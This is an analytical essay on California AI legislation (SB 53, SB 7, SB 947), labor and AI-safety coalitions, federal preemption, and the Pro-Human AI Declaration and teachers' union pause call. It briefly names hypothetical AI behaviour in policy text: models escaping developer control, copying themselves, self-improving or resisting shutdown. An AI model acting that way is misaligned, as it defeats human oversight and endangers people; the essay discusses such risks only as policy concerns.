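In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom received two more AI bills from the California Legislature. Safety groups co-sponsored SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and unions sponsored SB 7, on employers' use of software to discipline or fire workers. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29 and vetoed SB 7 on October 13. The same legislators handled both bills in the same months, so the lists of supporters are fairly good evidence of whether either group was helping the other.

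### SB 53: publish a safety plan and follow it

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, started again with a much smaller bill, SB 53. In April, the bill would only have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener added duties for developers after the experts Newsom had convened published their final report in June.

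The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis dated September 11, sets out the later version. That version applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must write, publish and follow a plan that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and use outside evaluators. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use only internally.

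Any frontier developer, large or small, has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

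The committee's staff rightly called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach". It requires developers to disclose their precautions and follow them, whereas SB 1047 would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. To reduce opposition, Wiener dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. His office also promised in a press release, *What They Are Saying*, that the bill "does not impose any new liability" for harm caused by AI systems.

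Labor got three of the 14 seats on the group that would plan CalCompute and would have to recommend ways to give priority to the state's existing public workers. The whistleblower rules come closest to ordinary labor law, but they protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors, whom SB 1047 would have covered. Unions usually fight this kind of exclusion, which leaves outside testers and auditors without protection under these rules.

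### SB 7: a human must check before a firing

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, covered software that assists or replaces a manager's judgment by scoring, classifying or making recommendations about people. It applied to nearly every employer, including the state, and protected independent contractors as well as employees.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), a July analysis, describes the broadest version of the bill. Employers would have had to tell workers at least 30 days before introducing an automated decision system, and could not have used one to predict a worker's beliefs, emotions or behavior. They also could not have relied primarily on software to discipline, fire or "deactivate" a worker (cut off a gig worker's access to an app). A human reviewer would have had to investigate and find supporting evidence,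 and the worker could have appealed. By October, supporters were describing three main requirements: advance notice, human review with corroborating evidence, and a right for workers to see 12 months of their own data once a year.

In EFF's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), a letter urging Newsom to sign, these supporters cited Amazon Flex delivery drivers who reported losing their jobs over road works and locked apartment buildings. Nurses who found shifts through gig companies reported that the companies deactivated them for missing work while ill. The bill would also have stopped employers from using software to predict which workers would exercise their legal rights. Unions had a direct interest in this provision, as one product on the market includes a "Union Vulnerability Index" that flags groups of workers who may be about to organize.

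The California Chamber of Commerce replied that the definition was broad enough to cover simple scheduling software, and that employers would send so many notices that nobody would read them. It also pointed out that a small restaurant often has only one manager, who could not hand an appeal to someone uninvolved in the original decision. These are fair objections to the notices and appeals, but they have little bearing on whether a person should look at the evidence before a warehouse worker loses her job.

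The Assembly passed SB 7 by 45 votes to 17, and the Senate by 28 to 9. In his veto message, Newsom accepted that unregulated systems could harm workers in some cases. But he objected that the bill required businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" to give notice, and restricted the use of customer ratings, which he considered a useful way to reward good employees. The passages legislative staff later quoted from the message contain no objection to human review of firings.

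When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that it ignored whether a model was used for critical decisions or sensitive data. SB 7 dealt with those uses, and he vetoed it too. His two veto messages are more consistent than they first appear, since in both he objected to rules that would cover harmless software. Still, a labor leader who had read the first message could reasonably have expected him to be more receptive to SB 7.

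SB 7 also had far more opponents than SB 53. The July analysis lists about 50, including hospitals, grocers, county governments and the Western Car Wash Association. The SB 53 analysis lists five opponents and four groups that wanted amendments. SB 53 affected a handful of AI companies, and one of them, Anthropic, supported it and told legislators that many developers already did most of what it required. It was much easier to regulate a few AI companies lightly than to regulate every employer in the state. The outcome in California fits the Bletchley signatories' complaint about priorities, but there is no sign that SB 53 caused the veto of SB 7.

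### Who backed whose bill

The table combines the two committees' lists of registered supporters. It includes every union on the SB 53 list, but only some of the safety groups on that list and some of the unions on the SB 7 list.

| Organization | SB 53 (model safety) | SB 7 (automated discipline and firing) |
|---|---|---|
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Supported | Co-sponsored |
| SEIU California | Supported | Supported |
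| Iron Workers' district council | Supported | Not listed |
| California Teamsters | Not listed | Co-sponsored |
| California Nurses Association | Not listed | Supported |
| SAG-AFTRA | Not listed | Not listed |
| Encode | Co-sponsored | Not listed |
| Secure AI Project | Co-sponsored | Not listed |
| Economic Security California Action | Co-sponsored | Not listed |
| Future of Life Institute | Supported | Not listed |
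| Redwood Research | Supported | Not listed |
| TechEquity Action | Supported | Supported |

Only three organizations appear on both full lists: the labor federation, SEIU California and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology and economic inequality. None of them works mainly on catastrophic risk. No group that works mainly on that risk was among SB 7's 45 registered supporters or signed the October letter to Newsom. The letter's signatories did include EFF and other digital rights groups, several Hollywood crew unions and a musicians' local.

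The support therefore went in only one direction, and it was not very strong. None of the three unions that backed SB 53 had registered support by April. The bill's list of supporters has 56 entries, including Encode under three names, but not SAG-AFTRA, the most famous supporter of SB 1047. Wiener's press release after the bill passed quotes researchers, start-up founders and charities but nobody from a union. *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), by the co-sponsor's affiliate Economic Security Project, mentions "celebrities" among the bill's backers but does not name any union.

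The federation and the Iron Workers registered support for SB 53, which makes it more likely that they had also backed SB 1047, as its sponsors claimed. Neither bill's analysis includes either organization's views on catastrophic risk.

An organization's absence from a bill's list of supporters does not prove that it opposed the bill. Staff warned that some groups might not have updated their positions on SB 53 after its last amendments, and an organization can approve of a bill without registering. Wiener voted for SB 7 in committee and on the Senate floor (California Legislature, 2025). But the absences of Encode and Economic Security California Action are hard to explain, because SB 7 was close to Encode's original work on algorithmic bias and Economic Security California Action already shared many of labor's complaints about large technology companies.

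Safety groups had reasons to stay out. They are small, and SB 7 mostly covered software that could never cause a catastrophe. Supporting it would have annoyed fifty business and local government lobbies without reducing the risk that most worries safety groups. Unions had a similar reason to stay out of the debate over SB 53, which does nothing to prevent automated firings, but three of them registered support anyway.

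The two sides also had similar principles. McNerney said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around", a statement PauseAI could easily have made. Kulveit and colleagues had discussed human oversight of critical decisions as one remedy for gradual disempowerment. Encode or the Future of Life Institute could easily have signed the October letter, which would have given unions some evidence that safety advocates cared about workers even when they didn't need the unions' help.

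### The unions' second attempt

The federation tried again on February 4, 2026, presenting a package of AI bills at the Sacramento event where union leaders warned Newsom about his presidential hopes. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said Newsom could not wait out his time in California and expect to avoid questions about "Big Tech billionaires that are trying to buy our government", according to a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney.

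The main bill was SB 947, a reintroduction of SB 7 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) describes as narrower than the original. McNerney wrote both bills, and they share much of their language. McNerney removed the provision on customer ratings in direct response to the veto of SB 7.

Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026, his last day to sign or veto bills before he leaves office in January. The law takes effect on July 1, 2027. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains several of the differences.

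| | SB 7 (vetoed in 2025) | SB 947 (signed in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Nearly all employment decisions | Mainly discipline and firing |
| Independent contractors | Covered | Not covered |
| Notice before a system is used | Required | Not required |
| Limits on customer ratings | Yes | No |
| Access to data | 12 months of the worker's own data, once a year | A description of the worker's own data, on request |

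No longer covering contractors is a serious loss. Supporters' leading examples in 2025 were delivery drivers and nurses who work through apps, and Rideshare Drivers United signed the letter for SB 7. Companies usually treat these workers as independent contractors. If that is their legal status, the new law does not protect the workers whose stories the unions told to get it passed.

National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) describes the core rule. An employer may not rely "solely" on software to discipline or fire an employee. If it relies "primarily" on software, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the employee in writing afterwards. The employer cannot use the result if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

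If a warehouse system scores an employee as too slow and recommends dismissal, a manager who just passes the recommendation on is breaking the law, but one who checks the records behind the score and agrees with them is probably complying. The law allows the reviewer to use the same data as the software, so the reviewer might confirm a mistake if, for example, a conveyor belt had broken down and the records did not show it. The law also doesn't define "primarily", so an employer may claim that the score was only one of several factors and that it owed the employee neither review nor notice. Lawyers expect to argue about this in court.

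Even so, an employer can no longer fire someone with no human involved, which does happen. Supporters of SB 947 cited a survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé website, in which 60 percent of managers used AI for important decisions about workers. A fifth of those, or about 12 percent of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input, though a website's survey is not the best evidence.

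The federation sponsored SB 947 without any safety group as a partner. The June analysis lists firefighters', teachers' and school employees' unions, and names EFF and TechEquity Action as members of the supporting coalition. It names no organization that works on catastrophic risk, although it does not list every coalition member. Nothing suggests that the one-way pattern of 2025 had changed in Sacramento.

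Newsom signed three other workplace laws the same day, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). AB 1883 restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems. AB 1331 generally forbids surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. SB 951, which the federation also sponsored, adds to the notices employers must already give before mass layoffs. If AI or other automation wholly or substantially causes the layoffs, the employer must identify the jobs it is cutting, the tasks it is automating and the type of technology. A state agency will publish summaries.

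SB 951 could be the most useful of the four to people outside the labor movement, although it does not prevent layoffs. PauseAI and others base arguments on job losses that employers rarely attribute publicly to AI. From 2027, California will have a public record of at least the large ones, but it will probably undercount them because employers will have some incentive to give another reason.

The threat to Newsom's presidential hopes may have helped persuade him to sign SB 947, but the unions had also given up much of what he had objected to in SB 7, and he might have signed the narrower bill without the threat. He was asked about 2028 on the day of the signing and said the moment to decide would come when it came, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. Gonzalez thanked him for showing the country how to begin regulating AI at work. The unions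 had done better with a second bill than the safety advocates had, because SB 947 kept human review, the central part of SB 7, while SB 53 kept very little of what made SB 1047 contentious.

### Preemption in Congress

Congress could preempt all these laws by passing a federal rule that blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. House Republicans tried this in 2025, when they passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. This was separate from the later proposal for a moratorium on data center construction.

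Unions, artists and safety groups all had reason to oppose the proposal. It threatened workplace rules like those in SB 7, which the Legislature was still considering, and safety rules like those in SB 53. It could also have affected state laws on digital replicas. Economic Security Project, whose affiliate co-sponsored SB 53, said that a moratorium would let the industry "act with impunity".

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to remove the moratorium. Tennessee had passed a law against copying musicians' voices with AI the year before, so artists' interests were prominent in the debate. Many groups contributed to the result, including child safety campaigners and state officials of both parties, so neither labor nor the safety advocates can take the credit.

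Supporters of preemption tried again later in the year, and Congress again declined. In December, President Trump issued an executive order meant to block state AI laws. His administration followed it with a framework for national legislation that would leave states much less room to regulate. At the end of September 2026, Newsom was still complaining that Washington had passed no comprehensive AI rules. Trump had just announced a voluntary accord under which technology companies would "self-police", and Newsom said California had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership".

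### The April 2026 letter

In April 2026, the AFL-CIO and 39 other organizations wrote to Congress about AI and workers. The labor side organized the letter. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists four leaders: the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, We Build Progress, Workshop and the Economic Policy Institute itself, a think tank close to the unions. The signatories include the main American unions for teachers, service workers, public employees, communications workers and grocery workers. The Writers Guild of America West and the National Association of Voice Actors signed for creative workers, but SAG-AFTRA did not sign.

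The letter's original 40 signers included two groups known for their work on AI safety policy, Encode (now called Encode AI) and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies in Washington for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America signed after the letter had gone to Congress, and the institute updated its page on May 7 to include both names.

Most of the letter is about work. The signatories warned that employers' use of AI could expose workers to discrimination and endanger their rights, privacy and economic stability. They praised bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labor market data, and asked House Democrats' new commission on AI to give particular weight to members who understand labor protections. They wanted Congress to set a national baseline "with a core focus on workers' rights and livelihoods".

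Their other main demand was that any federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. The safety groups probably cared about this demand most, though it is not specifically about workers. A federal floor would leave in place SB 53 and similar laws in other states such as New York, where legislators passed a bill on model safety in 2025.

None of the demands concerns catastrophic risk. The signatories did not ask for safety testing of frontier models, incident reporting or limits on dangerous capabilities, and they did not mention weapons, loss of control or extinction. They came closest when they said that a rigid federal law would fail to keep up with "constantly changing AI risks" and cited a poll in which 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted to keep existing rules for AI security. They used the poll to show that voters want regulation,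 but did not say what dangers the rules should prevent.

In Washington, the safety groups gave the unions support they had not given in Sacramento, by signing a labor letter that contained almost nothing about their own main worry. This is real reciprocity, and it weakens the charge that they only take an interest in workers when they need supporters for a safety bill. But signing was easier than supporting SB 7 would have been, because the letter endorsed no particular bill and the safety groups already opposed federal preemption for their own reasons. Across both years, unions gave more specific help than they received, because three of them backed a specific bill, SB 53, that did very little for their members.

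The agreement on preemption may also be less solid than the letter suggests. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, while SB 7 and the June version of SB 947 expressly let local governments protect workers more strongly. The safety groups that sponsored SB 53 were thus willing to accept a single statewide rule in place of local ones, at least as part of a compromise. SB 53 also lets the state accept a sufficiently strict federal standard in place of some of the bill's own requirements.

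Congress could exploit this difference. It might combine strong national safety rules for frontier models with an override of state AI laws, including those on employment. Safety advocates would then have to choose between the law they most want and their allies' ability to win state laws like SB 947. Congress might instead override only state laws on frontier models. That would barely affect the unions, so safety groups would have much less help defending SB 53.

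## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the teachers' union's call for a pause

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a Future of Life Institute document, contains 33 principles, one of which would prohibit superintelligence. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute endorsed it in March, before the Future of Life Institute signed labor's April 2026 letter to Congress. In December the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, went further and called for an immediate pause on dangerous frontier AI. No other union leader in these campaigns had come as close to PauseAI's position.

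### The meeting in New Orleans

In early January 2026, about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel to discuss AI at the invitation of Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that attendees did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included union representatives, church leaders, conservative academics, Trump supporters and the progressives who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president. The meeting's rules kept the guest list private, so it is unclear which unions were represented.

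Who approached whom is much clearer here than with SB 1047. Tegmark had already held a trial meeting in Manhattan, and Weingarten said "we" had spent a lot of time talking to him over the previous few months. She could not come to New Orleans but helped draft the declaration. She told Nguyen that the institute's outlook was remarkably similar to the AFT's guidelines for AI in schools.

The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 it had produced a more optimistic set of principles at a conference in Asilomar, California, with the support of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. Emilia Javorsky, an institute director, said that companies usually dominate meetings about AI because of their size and money. Excluding them also addressed a complaint from 2023, when critics asked why AI executives were helping to define the danger.

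Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, opened the meeting. Richardson, an official of the G20 Interfaith Forum, writes in *Keep the Future Human* that Aguirre described a "race to replace". Aguirre argued that companies were increasingly offering AI as a substitute for human labor and were racing toward systems that could take over human work altogether. The participants also discussed job displacement, and Richardson includes unions among the "countervailing forces" that they called for strengthening. The institute's 2023 pause letter had barely mentioned jobs.

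Ninety-four percent of attendees supported even the least popular position in the declaration, so only about five people did not support it.

### The principles

The declaration's preamble describes two paths. On the first, the race to replace, AI replaces people as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, "then in most jobs and decision-making roles", and power concentrates in unaccountable institutions and their machines. On the second, people use AI tools that they can trust and control. The first path resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

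"Race to replace" is a good phrase for a coalition. It can mean digital replicas to an actor, AI tutors to a teacher, and superintelligence to someone who fears extinction. It also avoids the weakness of the artists' complaint about theft, which is that a company can settle it by paying for licenses.

But it makes different problems sound more alike than they are. Tegmark said in Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job". The usual definition covers only cognitive tasks, which leaves out much of nursing and plumbing, and an employer would still have to find the AI cheaper than a worker. More importantly for a union, prohibiting superintelligence would not protect workers from the AI their employers already have.

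The 33 principles fall under five themes.

| Theme | Number of principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 7 | No race to superintelligence; an off-switch for powerful systems |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no government bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the Human Experience | 7 | Testing chatbots for harm to mental health; labels on AI-generated content |
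| Human Agency and Liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; rights over personal data |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | 7 | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives |

The clause on superintelligence repeats the institute's October 2025 statement almost word for word, including its two conditions for lifting the prohibition. Another clause would bar developers from designing systems that can copy themselves, "autonomously self-improve", resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

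Only one principle mentions work in the sense of employment. It says that decisions about AI's role in transforming "work, society, and civic life" need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". A union could cite it against a company that automates without consulting anyone, but democratic support doesn't require the consent of the affected workers. A popular act of Congress that made layoffs easier would satisfy the principle even if every union had opposed the law. A separate principle says that society should share AI's benefits broadly, without saying how.

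The principles do not mention unions, collective bargaining, wages or copyright. They would give people the right to delete their personal data from AI training sets, which might help an actor whose face is in the data but would do little for a novelist, since a novel is not personal data.

### Which labor organizations signed

The signatory list published with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) includes the AFT, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. Weingarten also signed as an individual, as did Jeffrey Bennett, SAG-AFTRA's general counsel, who had explained the actors' support for SB 1047 in 2024. Other signatories include several members of SAG-AFTRA's Los Angeles board and the association of audiobook narrators that had joined the Human Artistry Campaign. Nguyen also mentions a "Screen Writers Guild", but the institute's list of organizations includes no writers' union,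 so this is probably a mistake.

SAG-AFTRA's signature is the biggest change from the earlier campaigns. When the institute published its superintelligence statement in October 2025, actors signed only as individuals. Five months later, their union endorsed a document containing the same prohibition. But the prohibition was one of 33 clauses, and a union that mainly cared about labeling AI content or holding developers liable could have signed for those reasons.

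The institute originally told The Verge that the AFL-CIO had signed the declaration. The Verge later published a correction saying that the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate entity. The federation itself had not endorsed the declaration.

Even the Tech Institute gave only qualified support. In a supplemental statement on the declaration's website, it said it "supports the spirit" of the principles and affirmed the five theme headings. It did not mention superintelligence. It then listed eight policies of its own, including stronger collective bargaining, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research and development.

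The Tech Institute also wrote that "we must recognize the limitations that exist for this technology" and that AI could not replace the knowledge and hands-on work that many jobs require. It rejected the idea that AI adoption was inevitable. Safety advocates agree that people can still choose, but they worry because they expect AI to overcome most of its limitations. Someone who believes that AI cannot really do a nurse's job has reason to fear that hospitals will buy it anyway, but much less reason to fear that it will escape human control.

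The Future of Life Institute may have signed the Tech Institute's letter to Congress that spring to return the favor, but neither organization has described an exchange.

Many of the advocates and artists from the earlier campaigns signed the declaration, including ControlAI, PauseAI, Encode, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Ed Newton-Rex, who had organized the artists' 2024 statement on training data. The signature of Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, is more surprising because she co-founded the AI Now Institute, whose leaders had criticized the focus on extinction in 2023.

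By November the declaration's website claimed the support of 908 individuals and 313 organizations. The number of organizations means little, because the institute's spring list already included a photography business and a river club, and named several organizations twice. Although the institute had kept the AI industry out of the drafting, Mustafa Suleyman, who has led Microsoft's AI division, later signed as an individual.

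### The advertising campaign

The institute had already begun taking the same message to voters. On February 9 it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for state and federal AI safety rules. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, put the budget at up to $8 million and said the campaign was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

Aguirre's comment in Hardin's announcement shows how the institute was now making its case. He began with harm to children, then warned that AI companies would eliminate jobs and concentrate power in "a handful of billionaires and their machines". The institute presented the five states as places where people were already feeling AI's economic effects. It also had a February poll that found large majorities in favor of the principles it tested.

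The institute is a charity and cannot endorse candidates, but unions can back them through their political arms. An alliance with unions therefore offers political support that the institute cannot get through advertising. But nothing indicates that a union helped run or pay for the campaign.

### The teachers' union and the AI companies

The AFT had taken money from AI developers before it joined a coalition against them. Its nearly 1.9 million members include school and university staff, nurses and public employees. In July 2025 the union announced a National Academy for AI Instruction to train teachers, with $23 million from the industry over five years. Microsoft provides $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). The academy aims to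 train 400,000 educators, at a cost to the companies of about $57 each.

Weingarten's tone had changed by May 27, 2026, when she spoke at the National Press Club in Washington. Weingarten's *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on* (2026) is a ten-point plan for schools. Sparks (2026), in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*, describes its main points:

- no screens before third grade without a compelling reason, and no AI tools for students in elementary school
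- no companion chatbots for students under 16
- AI safety research and teacher training that do not depend on AI developers
- a tax on large technology companies to help people whose jobs AI disrupts

Jones and Beam (2026), in *In Pivot, Teachers Union Pitches 'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On' Plan*, saw the speech as a new position for a union that had partnered with OpenAI and Microsoft less than a year earlier. The break was only partial, as Weingarten also said, "I am not calling for a ban on AI or a bonfire of Chromebooks." She was talking about classroom measures, such as keeping chatbots away from seven-year-olds, which have very little to do with how powerful the next model is.

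In July, the more than 3,000 delegates at the union's convention voted to campaign for her plan. *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026) reports that they backed AI protections in labor contracts and a tax on AI developers. They also passed a resolution on pension investments, which Weingarten said would help trustees manage the risk of an AI bubble. The article mentions no decision on superintelligence or a frontier pause, although the AFT had already signed the declaration.

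On September 9, Weingarten and Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, presented an agreement between Microsoft and the academy that bars the company from training its models on data from students and teachers.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute brought much of the coalition together in public on September 15, at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Nearly 300 people attended, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). They included Gordon-Levitt, the actor Ashley Judd, clergy, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Weingarten spoke on a panel. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, was on the program, though the federation had not signed the declaration.

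Days before the assembly, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for AI development to slow down, and President Trump had replied that warnings of AI destroying humanity were "a HOAX". Sanders told the assembly he would introduce a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligence. He also wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, spoke right after Sanders. He attacked the technology industry just as fiercely, but wanted to cut China off from American chips and remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. In *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Curi (2026) concluded that the speakers broadly agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what those safeguards should be.

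Weingarten wrote about the risk of extinction five days later in the American Federation of Teachers column *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), which urged officials to make safety as important as innovation. VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quotes her as saying that warnings of rogue AI agents that could "dominate and even extinguish humanity" were "no longer the stuff of science fiction". The artists who wrote to Newsom in 2024 had used nearly the same line. Weingarten, however, led a union whose members had asked for nothing of the kind at their convention two months before.

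### Weingarten's call for a pause

In *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, published in her newsletter on December 1, 2026, Weingarten (2026) called for an immediate pause on the most dangerous frontier systems and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities. Her wording partly overlaps with the declaration's.

| | The declaration | Weingarten |
|---|---|---|
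| What should stop | Development of superintelligence | "development and deployment" of frontier systems that "pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks" |
| Until when | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | Until "meaningful, enforceable and independently verified safeguards are in place" |
| Self-improvement | Systems must not be able to "autonomously self-improve" | "We must prohibit recursive self-improvement" |
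| Say for workers | Democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work | "a meaningful role" for labor, among others, in setting limits on AI |

Her pause would take effect sooner and could cover more. The declaration would prohibit a kind of system that developers are still trying to build, whereas her pause would apply to frontier systems now, including their release to customers. Her pause would also be easier to lift, because a regulator who had checked a company's safeguards could let the company continue even if many scientists were unconvinced and the public disliked the idea. PauseAI's conditions, that AI must be provably safe and under democratic control, are stricter than hers.

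The scope of the pause depends on how "potentially catastrophic" is defined. If a government borrowed SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and counted any foreseeable chance of reaching it, the pause could stop work at most of the leading laboratories. If it let companies judge the risk themselves, few would volunteer to pause. Weingarten rejected voluntary assurances, so she evidently did not intend to leave the judgment to companies, but she did not specify a threshold.

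The ban on self-improvement has a similar gap. Weingarten defined it as systems modifying themselves "independently", in ways that could outrun "meaningful human oversight". A developer whose engineers approve each change could claim to comply even if AI had written nearly all the code. Aguirre had told the New Orleans meeting that models such as Anthropic's Claude could already write and improve their own code. He and an AI company would probably disagree about what the ban covers.

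This ban also offers teachers the least direct benefit of all the demands, since no school employs people to build AI systems. Safety groups had endorsed labor's demands in April, but this time a labor leader adopted the safety advocates' demands and added hardly any about jobs. She complained that companies race ahead with "too little regard" for workers' economic security, yet the pause would end once safeguards were in place, however many people had lost their jobs.

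Weingarten framed the call as a matter of public safety. She noted that some of the people building the most advanced systems were warning about them, and argued that no company should decide alone how much risk humanity must accept. By then she had been in contact with Tegmark for about a year or more. The industry insiders' warnings and the institute's persistence probably both influenced the call, though she did not say which mattered more.

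In the same statement she also used "existential" for a financial threat, repeating a warning about the debts behind the AI boom. She had asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to investigate those debts on September 15, the day of the assembly. The American Federation of Teachers' *AFT Demands Financial Regulators Investigate AI Bubble Risks to Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026) describes them as an "existential threat" to members' retirement security.

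The two concerns could conflict, because investors have valued AI companies on the assumption that they will keep building better models, and a pause would undermine that assumption. For example, if a pension fund had 10 percent of its money in such companies and a pause halved their value, the fund would lose 5 percent. That loss may well be worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe, and it might be larger if the bubble grew for another two years first. But Weingarten did not discuss the potential loss, which might matter to retired teachers.

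### Did the union adopt the call?

Weingarten, who leads the AFT, called for a pause in the first person ("I am calling for"), although the headline gave her title and much of the statement describes the union's work. There is no sign that the union's delegates or executive council had voted on a pause. The closest the union itself came to a decision was signing the declaration, which would prohibit only superintelligence.

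| Date | Step | Who acted | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Training academy | The union and three AI companies | Teachers' use of AI |
| March 2026 | Declaration | The union, and Weingarten in person | Many subjects, including superintelligence |
| May 2026 | Ten-point plan | Weingarten | Classrooms and a technology tax |
| July 2026 | Convention resolutions | Delegates | The May plan and pension investments |
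| September 20, 2026 | Column | Weingarten | AI safety, including extinction |
| December 1, 2026 | Call for a pause | Weingarten | Frontier AI and self-improvement |

The delegates re-elected the union's president to a tenth term in July, which gives her a strong claim to speak for them in general. Her claim is weaker on the pause, because they could not have known in July what she would ask for in December. She can cite a vote when she campaigns for limits on screens, but not when she calls for a stop to frontier AI. The convention meets every two years, so it will not debate the call until 2028 unless it holds a special session.

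No other union appears to have publicly endorsed or rejected the call. Their silence is hard to interpret because only days have passed since the statement and unions rarely criticize each other's presidents in public. SAG-AFTRA had signed a declaration that included a ban on superintelligence, but it had not asked for a pause on existing kinds of models.

Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, reported that some union leaders who embraced AI were facing resistance from ordinary members. Those members might welcome a union president who wants a pause, but they might also ask why she still runs an academy with OpenAI's money.

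### The companies' money

Critics have raised that question about the AFT since 2025. In *An Uncomfortable Union*, Cherkin and Champney compare the academy to courses on nicotine addiction paid for by a tobacco company, and argue that companies whose ultimate aim is to replace teachers should not fund the teachers' union. The World Socialist Web Site, whose publishers regard union leaders in general as allies of business, calls the September agreement with Microsoft a pact against the union's own members.

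Weingarten has answered parts of this. She says the union approached the companies: "they didn't come to us." According to Sparks, she also said the companies had kept their promise not to influence the curriculum but had been slower to accept the academy's safety and privacy standards because doing so would mean changing their products. In her May plan, she asks for publicly supported training independent of developers, which is close to admitting that the present arrangement is not ideal.

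Her call in December is the best evidence that the money has not bought her silence. Microsoft and OpenAI supply 98 percent of the academy's budget, yet she asked for a halt to some of the most valuable work that companies like them do.

Money can have subtler effects, though. She wrote that the call was not an invitation to "walk away from" companies that accept binding safeguards. She offered the union's rules for school suppliers as a model, writing that commitments must be binding and independently verified, "as we already require" of those suppliers. The World Socialist Web Site reports that the Microsoft agreement excludes general-purpose products such as Microsoft 365 and Copilot, protects only districts that ask for it, and expires after two years. If so, it is a poor model for regulating frontier AI, because frontier models are also general-purpose products.

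In New Orleans, the Future of Life Institute had excluded companies because their money gives them too much influence, but one of its most important labor allies ran a training program that three of those companies paid for.

### Sharing a stage with Bannon

The World Socialist Web Site also objects that Weingarten appeared at the assembly with Bannon, whom it calls a fascist. People who don't share the site's politics can still see the problem. The AFT represents university staff, including some in fields where many researchers come from China, and Bannon used the same event to demand that laboratories expel people by nationality.

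Weingarten had defended the coalition before the assembly. She told Nguyen that the AFT could press for children's safety on its own, but that lawmakers would be much more nervous if they also heard from other unions, religious organizations and people on the other side of politics. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show who attended the New Orleans meeting, made a similar argument, saying that most people would oppose poison in the water supply whatever their politics.

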